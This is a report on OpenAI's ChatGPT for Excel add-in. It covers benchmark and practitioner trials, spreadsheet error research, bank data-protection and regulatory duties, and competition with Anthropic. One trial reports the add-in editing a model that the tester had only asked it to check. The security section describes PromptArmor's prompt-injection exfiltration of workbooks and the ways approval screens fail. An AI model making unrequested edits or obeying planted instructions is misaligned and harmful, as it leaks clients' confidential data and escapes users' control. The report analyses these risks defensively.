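Independent benchmarks only partly support OpenAI's ranking of its models against Anthropic's. OpenAI's own benchmark put GPT-5.2 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 was clearly ahead in SpreadsheetBench 2. BankerToolBench supports OpenAI's ranking, with GPT-5.4 in first place. GPT-5.4 also did better than GPT-5.2 on 70% of the tasks, which supports OpenAI's claim that it was a real improvement, although bankers would not have sent any of its work without changes.

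## What practitioners' trials and reports of use show

Finance professionals who tried ChatGPT for Excel largely agreed with the bankers who reviewed GPT-5.4's work. They found that the add-in quickly produces a workbook that looks complete but that someone then has to repair. Their trials were small, though, and most of the testers had something to sell.

### Ankura's trial of five tools

The most useful trial is in the consulting firm Ankura's *Putting AI to the Test* (2026), because it tested the add-in on ordinary finance work. Ankura's team for chief financial officers gave identical prompts to ChatGPT in Excel, Claude for Excel, Microsoft's Copilot, and the free and paid versions of Shortcut. The prompts concerned a fictional retailer with three entities and about $180 million in revenue. The team used AI to write both the retailer's data and the prompts, which were each more than 500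 words long.

Each of the five tools built a long-range plan, a customer profitability analysis and a 13-week cash flow forecast, which companies use to see whether they can pay their bills over the next quarter. The tools all produced structurally complete models in 7 to 10 minutes, but none was ready for use. Every tool either got basic formulas wrong or left the structure incomplete or inconsistent. Ankura concluded that the tools are worth using to lay out a model, but people still have to rework the formulas.

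Ankura's article gives no scores. Shortcut (2026), the winner, published these on its own website:

| Tool | Long-range plan | 13-week cash flow | Customer profitability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut Pro | 3.8 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude for Excel | 3.1 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Copilot | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT in Excel | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Shortcut Free | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

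Shortcut doesn't give the scale, so we can't tell how bad a 1.9 is. It ranks ChatGPT last, behind its own free version, although ChatGPT has the higher overall score. It also says GPT-5.5 powered the add-in, which is almost certainly wrong, because a repost of the article, Muroff's *Putting AI To The Test* (2026), is dated 28 April, a week before OpenAI moved the add-in from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The scores are probably genuine, and ChatGPT is well behind Claude for Excel and Copilot on all three models.

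### An earlier test against human analysts

Wall Street Prep, which trains junior bankers, ran a similar test before the add-in existed. In *Ranking the Best AI Tools for Financial Modeling (2026)*, Feldman (2026) asked four tools to build a three-statement model of Apple from a single prompt. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, produced its Excel file outside Excel. It scored 2.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for Shortcut, 5.5 for Claude, 4.4 for Copilot and 6.4 for a weak human analyst.

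The human score is less reliable than it looks because no analyst took this test. It reflects what Wall Street Prep typically sees from its weaker trainees. The overall score also mixes speed with quality. ChatGPT took almost an hour and asked no questions about the assignment, so it got zero for speed and understanding. But speed doesn't explain the gap, because without that category ChatGPT's average rises to only 2.9 and the weak analyst's rises to 7.1.

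ChatGPT did fairly well at finding Apple's past results, scoring 7 out of 10 for accuracy and sourcing, ahead of Shortcut, Claude and the weak analyst. It did badly at building the model. It often hardcoded values that should have been calculated, and it made the most mistakes on the balance sheet.

Most of the tools also relied on plugs, which are figures set to whatever amount makes the balance sheet balance. In the small company's workbook, a plug would hide the 0.8 gap that helps a modeller notice the 42 typed into the cash line.

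Wall Street Prep sells financial modelling courses, a certificate in AI for finance, and advice on AI tools to more than 50 investment firms. A finding that the tools are promising but need skilled supervision suits all three businesses. However, the company published its prompt, its scores for each category and the workbooks, so readers can check the marking.

The test is now mainly of historical interest, because the ranking still describes ChatGPT as not yet integrated with Excel, even though Feldman promised quarterly updates. The result dates from no later than 22 February, when Christie (2026) was advertising it for Shortcut in *#1 Excel AI Agent*.

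### Fast answers and unrequested edits

Career Principles' *Testing 4 of the Best AI Tools in Excel* compared the add-in with Claude, Copilot and a specialist tool called Tracelight on five tasks. Tracelight, which sponsored the article, won. Kenji Farre, the instructor who ran the test, says the sponsorship didn't affect the scoring. His descriptions of particular faults are more useful than the ranking, because anyone with the add-in can check them by trying the same tasks.

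ChatGPT came second overall and was the fastest on four of the five tasks. It took 47 seconds to extract Amazon's balance sheet from an annual report of more than 90 pages, but it entered the subtotals as fixed numbers instead of formulas. It built a 12-month forecast with a menu for switching between scenarios in 43 seconds, but the calculations broke when Farre switched scenarios. When he asked for pivot tables, Excel's tool for summarising data, it entered fixed figures that looked like pivot tables and left out part of the data.

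The add-in did best at finding errors that Farre had planted in a model, including a formula with an 8% rate typed into it. This took 34 seconds. But Farre had asked only for a check, and ChatGPT also changed the model. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement at launch that ChatGPT asks permission before changing a workbook.

Single-prompt tests like these are a fair way to compare first drafts, but they don't show what an analyst could achieve in an hour of working with the tool. Their results also vary by chance. Shortcut made many mistakes in the historical data the first time Feldman ran the Apple prompt, but almost none on a rerun.

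Ankura expects follow-up requests to improve the results, which is likely when the user points out a specific error. But more requests can also make a spreadsheet model worse. In *I'm a 30-Year FP&A Exec*, Altman (2026) describes building a customer value model with Claude in Excel. The first version was good. He then kept asking for one more adjustment or chart until the numbers no longer agreed and the charts were misleading.

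Newer models still produce many workbooks that need repair. In results that OpenAI published from its customer Model ML, GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5 each got 83.3% of the key outputs right when building Excel models. Every key output was right in only 50% of GPT-5.6 Sol's workbooks and 60% of GPT-5.5's. If the test used 30 workbooks, which would fit these percentages, GPT-5.5 led by only three. Model ML was comparing language models, so these figures don't describe the Excel add-in.

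### How often people get spreadsheets wrong

People also make a lot of spreadsheet errors, so a bank should compare the add-in with its own analysts rather than with perfection. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) brings together decades of research on these errors. The second row of the table also gives a result from an earlier review, *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008).

| Question | Studies | Result |
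|---|---|---|
| How many cells do people get wrong? | 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone | 3.9% |
| How many small spreadsheets contain an error? | Laboratory studies, about 1,000 people, mostly 25 to 50 cells | 51% |
| How many spreadsheets in real use contain an error? | Inspections of 85 spreadsheets, several days each | 94% |
| How many errors do reviewers find? | Nine experiments, more than 1,000 people | 60% |

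Small error rates add up for people as they do for AI models. If a final figure depends on 100 cells and each has an independent 3.9% chance of being wrong, there is about a 98% chance that at least one is wrong. With 25 cells, the chance is about 63%.

The 94% may overstate the problem a little, since companies may be more likely to pay for an inspection when they already doubt a spreadsheet. But most of these errors were probably not trivial. The accounting firm KPMG found errors in 91% of the 22 spreadsheets it inspected, and according to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), it counted only errors that would matter to someone making a decision.

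Experience prevents fewer spreadsheet errors than one might expect. In one experiment, business students who had spent at least 250 hours developing spreadsheets made errors at about the same rate as undergraduates.

The 3.9% is lower than the roughly 10% of cells that the best model got wrong on *SpreadsheetBench 2*'s modelling tasks, but the tasks were different and the errors may have been counted differently, so people are not necessarily more accurate. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) describes an audit of 50 working spreadsheets, which found that one mistake affected about ten cells on average. A study that counts mistakes will therefore report a much lower rate than one that counts every wrong cell. None of these trials made a fair comparison, in which analysts and the add-in would build the same workbooks and the errors would be counted in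 the same way.

Human errors can also go unnoticed for years. Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, studied 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures. In one, a hardcoding error in an actuary's spreadsheets reportedly led a South African pension fund to overpay departing members for several years.

### Are AI errors harder to find?

Reviewers miss about 40% of the errors people make in workbooks. No study cited here measures whether reviewers miss more when AI builds the workbook, but there are several reasons to think they would on a quick read.

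AI errors can look very orderly. If a person mistypes the revenue formula in year six of a ten-year forecast, that year may stand out, and Excel may flag the formula as different from its neighbours. But if an AI model writes the wrong formula in year one and copies it across, all ten years agree. Thorne and Collins predict this pattern, with fewer small slips and more mistakes repeated throughout, but their 121 cases don't test the prediction.

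Totals can also be correct when the figures behind them are wrong. In Feldman's test, Shortcut and Claude invented some of Apple's historical figures, and the wrong lines still added up to the right subtotals. He judged that checking every cell would take longer than typing in the numbers by hand.

An AI-built workbook may include a check that doesn't work. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) describes workbooks in which each test has a status cell and a master cell summarises them. If a test breaks and its status cell shows an Excel error, the master cell can skip it and display "OK". A reviewer who relies on the master cell would then miss the broken test.

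The same benchmark found that AI agents now generally use live formulas and show typed numbers in blue, and that the Excel add-ins consistently produced summaries with live formulas. Hardcoded values may therefore have become rarer and easier to find since the spring.

Much depends on whether users check the output. In the user study for *TableTalk* (2025), an experimental spreadsheet assistant, participants did very little testing, and evaluators later found errors in the formulas. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents an Excel add-in meant to make checking easier. It pauses after each step, explains the step and shows the formula. Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, used both this add-in and an agent that made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

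The participants understood the step-by-step agent's work better and trusted it more. But they completed 53% of the subtasks with it and 50% without it, so their trust grew much more than their success. One participant said that trusting the agent made them feel less need to check thoroughly. The study had only 16 participants, so it could have missed a real improvement in accuracy. Still, a bank shouldn't assume that an analyst who approved every step caught every error.

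Software can do some of the checking, though older tools don't help much. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) found that Excel's own error checker and a commercial product were almost useless on errors people had made naturally. Language models look more promising. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025) tested 20 of them on a simple spreadsheet with 12 planted errors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12 and Copilot found four. A second AI model could be a useful extra reviewer, but the models' poor debugging scores on large workbooks are a reason not to rely on it alone.

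### Who uses the add-in and what it saves

OpenAI has published no figures for how many people use ChatGPT for Excel, how often they use it or how many of its edits they keep. General ChatGPT figures are no substitute, because they include people who may never have opened the Excel panel. Anthropic reports that Shortcut has more than 100,000 users at over 1,000 companies, but that number comes from a customer story promoting Anthropic's models and doesn't show how many use Shortcut regularly.

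The named customer in OpenAI's launch post is the investment firm Hg. Its head of AI, Amr Ellabban, said that ChatGPT had "materially accelerated" research and due diligence, the investigation of a company before buying it. He was describing ChatGPT in general, didn't mention the add-in and gave no measurement. His statement is reasonable evidence that Hg values ChatGPT, but OpenAI selected it for an announcement, so Hg's experience may be much better than the typical customer's. Morgan Stanley and Evercore haven't published results from the add-in either.

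Independent experts' opinions have similar limits. Schnoor, in *Augmenting financial modelling with AI*, found most AI modelling tools decent but not great at building full models, and called Claude Opus 4.6 a "gamechanger". He runs the Financial Modeling Institute, which accredits modellers. In June, Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel built for the era of frontier finance* (2026) named the institute as a partner, so readers will need to treat the institute's future views on Copilot with more caution.

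Surveys show that finance departments widely use AI, but they rarely distinguish between products. In a survey of 200 American chief financial officers, reported in CFO Leadership's *The AI Model Wars Are Over. The Workflow Wars Just Started*, 72% said they used AI tools and only 14% reported a clear, measurable return. The others may have gained nothing or saved time that nobody measured. JMCO's *How Finance Teams Are Using Claude, Copilot, and ChatGPT Inside Excel* (2026) lists uses such as explaining differences between two periods, repairing formulas and building scenarios. JMCO, an accounting firm that sells advice on AI, gives no figures for how common each use is.

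There also appears to be no controlled study that times finance staff with and without the add-in and includes the time they spend checking. *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis* (2026), a paper for a conference on spreadsheet risks, can't substitute for such a study. It covers a rival add-in that scored well above ChatGPT in Ankura's trial, and it limits its favorable verdict to basic work.

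Whether the add-in saves time depends heavily on how long its drafts take to check and repair. Feldman estimates that a strong analyst needs two to three hours to build the Apple model well. At the midpoint of that range, a ten-minute draft would save time only if the analyst could check and repair it in less than about two hours and twenty minutes. An analyst could easily meet that limit on a simple budget, but if the draft were a large model with invented figures and plugs, starting from an empty sheet might be faster.

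## Data protection, security and financial rules

A bank also has to decide which workbooks its staff may open in the add-in. The hardest case is a model for an unannounced takeover. Suppose the target's shares trade at 100 and one cell of the workbook holds a planned offer price of 130. Anyone who saw that cell could buy shares at 100 and expect to sell them for close to 130 once the offer was announced.

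Lawyers call such a figure material non-public information, meaning that the public doesn't have it and it would matter to a reasonable investor. A code name on the file does little to hide a listed company, because its revenue and number of shares usually identify it.

### Where the contents of the workbook go

When the banker types "Raise the offer to 140 and show the effect on the buyer's return," ChatGPT processes the request, any attachments and the parts of the workbook the software selects as relevant. The language model runs on remote servers, so the offer price almost certainly leaves the banker's computer. Mentioning a sheet with @ focuses the request on it, but OpenAI doesn't present this as a way to keep the other sheets private.

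According to OpenAI's help article, the add-in stores the user's data locally, where the user can download or delete it, and OpenAI may keep some logs for 30 days for safety and integrity purposes. It is unclear from the article whether those logs include cell contents. OpenAI must also hold some records for Enterprise customers, because their compliance staff can retrieve prompts and responses through its Compliance API. A bank should therefore ask how long OpenAI keeps each copy rather than assume that everything is deleted after 30 days.

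The help article also warns that, under Microsoft's terms for marketplace add-ins, Microsoft may be able to read the workbook, attachments and prompts. OpenAI's marketplace listing says the add-in may share some of this material with OpenAI and Microsoft in order to read and update files. Neither document shows that anyone at Microsoft actually reads customers' workbooks. A bank that keeps its files in Microsoft's cloud already trusts Microsoft with the workbook, so its main new exposure is the prompts and attachments. But its existing contract with Microsoft may be stricter than the marketplace terms, and its lawyers need to establish which prevails. OpenAI also supplies a file that lets an administrator install the add-in without the marketplace, but doesn't explain whether that changes Microsoft's rights.

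The type of account determines whether OpenAI may train its models on the workbook. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from ChatGPT Enterprise, and it has long treated Business and Edu plans the same way. On a personal account, the add-in follows the user's ChatGPT training setting, which has traditionally been on by default. A banker who signed in with a personal Plus account could therefore let OpenAI train on the 130. A later model would be unlikely to repeat one number from one chat, but the bank would have lost control of a client's secret and might have broken its confidentiality agreement.

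This difference between accounts may also explain why OpenAI offered the add-in to businesses in the EU at launch but not to Plus and Pro subscribers there, though its launch post gives no reason. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an employer is mainly responsible for personal data that a supplier handles on its instructions, whereas OpenAI itself has that responsibility for individual subscribers' data. OpenAI may have wanted more time to meet this responsibility, or it may have been widening access in stages.

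Using the add-in can reveal a deal even if the workbook stays private. If a banker asks for the target's latest results, the web search or the request to a data provider will include the company's name. One request reveals little, but twenty in a week about the same small company, all from a bank's takeover team, could suggest a deal. Bankers run the same risk when they use a data provider's own software, so a bank may already have contract terms with the provider that cover it, but it is less likely to have any that cover web searches.

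### What each control protects

Most of the controls OpenAI offers firms come with ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI described several of the others when it announced ChatGPT for Financial Services in September.

| Control | Risk it reduces | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Excel access off by default at launch | Staff use the add-in on deal files before the bank has assessed it | Staff sign in with personal accounts |
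| Access by role | People who don't need the add-in use it | Mistakes by people who do have access |
| Regional storage and processing, where available | Data ends up in a country that a contract or regulator rules out | Leaks within the region, and Microsoft's separate access |
| Encryption, with keys that the customer can manage | Someone steals stored data or intercepts it on the way | The assistant itself sends data to the wrong place |
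| Adjustable retention | OpenAI holds sensitive data for longer than necessary | A short setting deletes records that the bank must keep |
| Exportable logs | The bank can't reconstruct what staff asked | The logs record a leak but don't stop it |
| Separate workspaces | Traders find the deal team's material through ChatGPT | Someone shares the workbook by email or in a folder |
| Read and write switches for apps | The assistant changes or fetches data in a connected system | Misuse of the actions that remain on |

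Personal accounts are probably the biggest gap in a bank's controls, because anyone can get the add-in free and the Enterprise setting controls only the bank's own workspace. A bank can block the marketplace and have a Microsoft 365 administrator assign the add-in to particular people, but they could still sign in with a personal account unless the bank also blocks personal logins. In the combined add-in, Excel was off by default at launch and Word was on, so if an administrator never changed the settings, bankers might be able to open a draft offer letter in ChatGPT but not the spreadsheet model behind it.

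Separate workspaces matter because many banks that advise on takeovers also trade shares. These banks use rules and system permissions, called an information barrier, to keep the deal team's information from the traders. If the two groups use separate ChatGPT workspaces, a trader shouldn't be able to find the deal team's chats or shared files there. But the workbook is still an ordinary Excel file, and the barrier fails if a banker saves it in a folder that traders can open. The bank also has to move people between workspaces promptly as they join and leave deals.

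The exported logs contain prompts and responses. OpenAI doesn't claim they show every cell before and after an edit, so a bank that wants to trace how 130 became 140 would also need saved versions of the workbook. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* includes a separate log format for data connections, which could help show what outside data the banker fetched.

### The duties that bind the bank

The binding rules that matter most in this case were not written for AI assistants. They apply whatever tool the banker uses.

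| Law or rule | Duty | Consequence for the takeover workbook |
|---|---|---|
| US Securities Exchange Act | Brokers must have written policies to prevent misuse of material non-public information | The policies need to cover the add-in and personal accounts |
| Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission | Brokers must keep business communications for at least three years | Logs that last 30 days are not enough |
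| UK and EU market abuse regulations | Nobody may disclose inside information except in the normal course of their work | The bank needs a proper reason and confidentiality terms before data goes to a supplier |
| MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms | Firms must keep records of their services, generally for five years | The bank may have to keep the model and the exchanges that shaped it |
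| DORA, the EU's law on financial firms' technology risks | Firms must manage and register their contracts with technology suppliers | The contract with OpenAI has to meet these requirements |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | Named managers answer for particular areas of the business | One of them answers for the team that uses the add-in |

The EU's AI Act adds little here. It places strict duties on AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness, but its list of high-risk uses does not include valuing companies.

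It isn't settled whether every prompt counts as a business communication. "Make the headings blue" hardly needs to be kept for three years. But the request to test an offer of 140 shows what price the bank was considering and when, which an investigator looking into suspicious trading would want to know. Users can delete chats stored in the add-in, so the bank should export them to a central record. Keeping every prompt is simpler than asking bankers to sort them, but it creates a large store of confidential information that the bank has to protect.

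A bank that uses the add-in is responsible to its clients and regulators for errors in its advice. For example, the add-in might type 130 into the formula for the purchase price instead of a reference to the offer cell. When the banker raises the offer to 140, the buyer's calculated return doesn't change, and the bank wrongly tells its client that the higher bid would not reduce its return. OpenAI states in its help article that ChatGPT is not a financial adviser and tells users to verify its work. The bank might have a claim against OpenAI under their contract, but it would still have a duty to supervise its staff.

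FINRA, which oversees American brokers, applies its rules regardless of the technology and holds firms responsible when they use generative AI, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has reminded firms using AI agents that the business and its senior managers remain responsible for meeting their obligations, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

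### What the guidance adds

FINRA's annual report creates no new rules, but its examiners will look at how firms handle the subjects it covers, according to GRC Report's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk*. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda* reports that FINRA urges firms to test AI tools for accuracy and to log prompts and outputs.

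FINRA's 2026 report also covers AI agents for the first time. The risks it lists include agents that act beyond the user's intention and agents that disclose sensitive information, according to Deschamps Marquis in *FINRA's 2026 report addresses emerging trends and current practices*. The add-in has already acted beyond a user's intention on a small scale, when it changed a model that the instructor Kenji Farre had only asked it to check.

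In April 2026, three American banking regulators replaced guidance from 2011 on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty or misused model. *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic in spreadsheets, so the small company's six cells would not count, though a detailed takeover valuation might. The guidance does not cover generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly.

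As a result, a bank could apply the guidance to the finished valuation but not to the assistant that built it, which is a little odd. The guidance isn't enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. But the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to generative AI.

In November, the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. The framework covers both ordinary and advanced AI tools, which it calls "super intelligence", the term that a recent executive order substituted for "artificial intelligence". Its central idea is that controls should increase with the consequences of failure rather than the sophistication of the software (OCC, 2026). A simple program that can start payments may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

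The Excel add-in falls between those two. It can't make payments, but it can change the model that a client's board relies on for an offer price. By the OCC's reasoning, a bank could allow it freely for a team's travel budget but require a second person to review its work on the takeover model. The framework sets no enforceable standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), but it gives banks a good idea of what examiners may ask.

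The FCA issued two documents in the autumn. *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice, and *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for firms and technology providers. Lawyers disagree about how useful the examples are. The law firm Latham & Watkins said they help in applying existing rules, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). David Rundle of the law firm BCLP argued that they reveal little about what the regulator expects, in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). His complaint matters to the manager responsible for the takeover team, who knows who will answer for a failure but not exactly which precautions would be enough.

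European supervisors have recently focused on risks larger than spreadsheet errors. Reuters reported that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans in case AI causes serious disruption (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators have asked banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. These questions are not rules, but a bank would find them hard to answer without knowing which staff used the add-in.

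### Text that misleads the assistant

Most of the controls above assume that the assistant acts on behalf of its user. But a language model receives both the user's request and the workbook's contents as text, and it can't always distinguish the user's instructions from text that someone else wrote in a cell. An attacker can exploit this through indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in a file or web page, where the user may never see them.

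A takeover model contains a lot of material from outside the bank, such as the target's own files, market data and analysts' research. Any of these sources could contain instructions planted by an attacker. Because the add-in can send data over the internet, an assistant that follows those instructions could leak confidential information about the deal.

*ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*, by the security company PromptArmor, demonstrates an attack on OpenAI's sister product for Google Sheets. A user imports outside data that contains hidden text and asks ChatGPT to combine it with a confidential financial model. ChatGPT then sends the model to an outsider, and the theft spreads to other workbooks in the user's account, 12 in total. The attack succeeds even though the user has set ChatGPT to ask before making edits. Users downloaded the product more than 185,000 times in its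 first month.

PromptArmor reported the flaw to OpenAI on 8 May 2026, followed up twice and published on 25 May. It says OpenAI sent only an automated reply. Seventeen days is a short time to fix a product, and many security researchers allow 90, but it was long enough for OpenAI to respond. PromptArmor reports no fix, and OpenAI's help article doesn't mention the danger. The Google Sheets demonstration doesn't prove that the Excel version had the same flaw, because the two programs let add-ins do different things.

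Other companies' spreadsheet assistants have had similar faults. PromptArmor found that Claude for Excel and a spreadsheet tool from the finance company Ramp could both leak financial data. Ramp fixed its product in March, and Anthropic made its approval screen clearer, according to PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets*. Also in March, Microsoft fixed a serious Excel flaw that could have let an attacker steal data through Copilot without the victim clicking on anything, according to TechRadar's *This 'fascinating' Microsoft Excel security flaw teams up spreadsheets and Copilot Agent* (2026). PromptArmor benefits commercially from concern about AI security, but the vendors' repairs are good evidence that the problem is real, and choosing a different assistant would not remove it.

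### How far a user's approval protects

The permission step, OpenAI's main safeguard inside the workbook, can stop a mistake such as an edit to the wrong growth rate. It is much weaker against a deliberate attack, because it works only if the user sees the dangerous action, understands it and can refuse it.

Each of these conditions has failed in practice. Before Anthropic improved it, the approval screen in Claude for Excel hid the part of the edit that would have sent data out, so even a careful user could have approved it. In Google Sheets, the theft didn't depend on the user's approval. PromptArmor also found that the stop button didn't halt an action that had already begun. The OCC's framework distinguishes between a person who approves each action beforehand and one who monitors the system with a practical ability to step in. In the Google Sheets demonstration, the user effectively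 could not approve the action beforehand or step in to stop it.

Approval offers even less protection when users are in a hurry. Suppose a banker working on the takeover model gets 60 permission requests in an evening and reads one in five properly. A single harmful request among them has an 80% chance of getting through, even if careful reading would always catch it. Requiring approval less often doesn't help. PromptArmor reports that "GPT for Excel and Sheets", apparently its name for OpenAI's product, requires approval only once per session and then allows further edits, so the banker may approve a harmless change and never see a request for a harmful one. People may also become less careful once they have approved something. The small study of a step-by-step Excel assistant suggested this, since its users' trust grew far more than their success.

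A bank gets better protection by limiting what ChatGPT can access. The banker can open outside data in a separate workbook with nothing confidential in it, ask ChatGPT to clean it there, and copy only the checked numbers into the takeover model, which leaves any hidden text behind. An administrator can switch off data connections the deal team doesn't need. A team in the middle of a live bid may not have time for these precautions, in which case the banker can change 130 to 140 by hand.

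## What OpenAI's business decisions show about its workplace strategy

OpenAI is asking banks to manage these risks because it wants them to use ChatGPT for far more than spreadsheets. Forlini reported in September that OpenAI hopes ChatGPT for Financial Services will be "the one product" that a bank with tens of thousands of employees ever needs.

### Inside Excel or inside ChatGPT

OpenAI could sell AI to office workers by drawing them into ChatGPT or by putting ChatGPT inside the programs they already use. An analyst with a workbook open has little reason to leave Excel to change one growth rate, so people can adopt an add-in without changing their habits. The drawback is that Microsoft controls Excel. After its updates in September and October, some Windows users of Claude for Excel found their chat history and uploaded skills missing, and Anthropic has had to work with Microsoft on a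 fix. OpenAI's add-in also runs in Excel and could have similar problems.

Inside ChatGPT, OpenAI controls the whole interface, and an agent can work on several files at once. If the small company's board wants a forecast, a slide deck and a covering memo, it makes sense to ask for all three in one place. But the analyst has to start work in a new application and will probably still open the forecast in Excel to check it.

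OpenAI builds workplace tools into ChatGPT and also brings its models to other companies' office software. It began with Operator and deep research, two agents inside ChatGPT that it later combined into ChatGPT Agent, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work to automate workplace tasks as AI race intensifies*. It then released add-ins for Excel, Google Sheets, PowerPoint and Word between March and September 2026. On 9 July 2026, it launched ChatGPT Work, which gathers material from a user's apps and files and produces finished documents, spreadsheets and presentations (Reuters (2026)). The same day, it announced in *GPT‑5.6 is now the preferred model in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) that its newest models would also power Microsoft's assistant.

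The two approaches increasingly overlap. Codex can edit an open workbook through the add-in, and credits bought in Codex also pay for work in Excel. Joseph Kim, who leads the financial product, said his team wanted "new ways of doing the work, rather than just making the existing ways faster," but the add-in mostly makes the existing ways faster. With the add-in and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI has a product for bankers whether or not they stay in Excel.

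### Why finance came first

OpenAI aimed its first Office add-in mainly at finance, but it is also targeting other industries. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told reporters that OpenAI was building products for cybersecurity and software engineering. Its November price list includes special models for law, life sciences and cybersecurity, but none for finance.

OpenAI gave two reasons for the choice in its launch post. Financial modelling and research often take analysts hours or days, so speeding them up could save a lot of expensive time. Teams can also audit the formulas because the calculations run in Excel. The second reason holds only when the add-in writes formulas, which independent testers found it did not always do. OpenAI assumed that teams use spreadsheets heavily, describing the add-in as working with the formulas and structures they "already rely on".

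Banks' budgets are probably a large part of the attraction for OpenAI, though the launch post doesn't mention them. One contract with a bank of the size OpenAI has in mind could bring in more paying users than thousands of small firms. Forlini reported that AI companies hope products for particular industries will make their revenue from organisations grow faster.

OpenAI's post doesn't mention competition either, but outside observers offer it as an explanation. EMARKETER saw the add-in as a sign that OpenAI wanted to compete seriously for businesses after its early success with consumers, and Nolan described the enterprise market as Anthropic's stronghold. They are very likely right, since Anthropic had been selling a financial product for eight months.

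OpenAI may also have a technical reason, though it hasn't said so. A program passes or fails its tests, and much of a financial model can likewise be marked right or wrong. That makes both easier to grade than a strategy memo, and so easier to train an AI model on.

### The contest with Anthropic

Anthropic launched Claude for Financial Services in July 2025, 14 months before OpenAI's own package for financial institutions, and expanded it later in 2025. It combined Claude and Claude Code with ready-made data connections and links to source material, according to TechInformed. Claude for Excel was already a direct competitor when OpenAI's add-in arrived in March 2026. Anthropic also brought Claude to Word five months before ChatGPT for Word arrived. ChatAI's *Anthropic Brings Claude AI to Microsoft Word, Challenging Copilot* (2026) reported the beta in April.

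OpenAI usually released its products later than Anthropic but opened them to more people. Claude for Word was initially limited to Team and Enterprise customers, while ChatGPT for Word launched on every plan, including Free. The two companies' Excel add-ins differ in ways that would matter to a bank, but both can fetch data from S&P Global, LSEG and Daloopa, both use skills, and neither fully supports macros.

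| | ChatGPT for Excel | Claude for Excel |
|---|---|---|
| Free users | Limited use | No access |
| Related Microsoft add-ins | PowerPoint, Word | PowerPoint, Word, Outlook |
| One conversation across programs | Not in OpenAI's help articles | Yes |
| Use through another company's cloud | Not in OpenAI's help articles | Amazon, Google or Microsoft |
| Blocking workbooks by confidentiality label | Not in OpenAI's help articles | In beta for Enterprise |
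| Warning about hidden instructions in files | Not in OpenAI's help articles | Yes |

The cloud option is probably the most valuable of these to a large bank. A bank that already buys computing from Amazon can run Claude for Excel through that arrangement, and its staff don't need Claude accounts, whereas users of OpenAI's add-in sign in with a ChatGPT account. The confidentiality labels are also useful, because a bank that labels its takeover models could stop Claude from working with them. But Claude for Excel doesn't follow a firm's custom settings for how long to keep data, and its activity is missing from the Enterprise audit logs, although compliance staff can retrieve the sessions another way.

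Anthropic also gives blunter warnings than OpenAI. It tells customers to use the add-in only with trusted spreadsheets and says its own testing found ways to make Claude extract sensitive information. A bank's security team would learn more from Anthropic's page than from OpenAI's, though that doesn't make Claude safer than ChatGPT.

Neither company can keep competitors out of Excel. In July 2026, less than five months after OpenAI's beta, Hale (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI has built a Microsoft Excel Grok plug-in, for some reason* that the company behind Grok had an Excel product too. Any developer can build an Excel add-in, so a company with a capable language model only needs to connect it to Excel. Grok's arrival suggests that having a panel in Excel gives OpenAI little protection and that a bank can change assistants without changing its workbooks, though it doesn't show that Grok for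 Excel works well.

### How OpenAI charges for the add-in

OpenAI offers limited free use of the add-in and charges for more through subscriptions and credits. The allowance on Plus and Pro also covers ChatGPT Work and the other Office add-ins, so an analyst who uses it up on a long programming job may have to buy credits to finish a forecast. Credits last 12 months, according to OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)*.

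Firms had free use until 2 June. Now each user on the Business plan has an allowance and can draw on the firm's credits after that, while an Enterprise customer buys a shared pool of credits. According to OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*, Enterprise users can keep working after the pool runs out, and OpenAI may bill the firm for the extra use, unless an administrator sets a limit.

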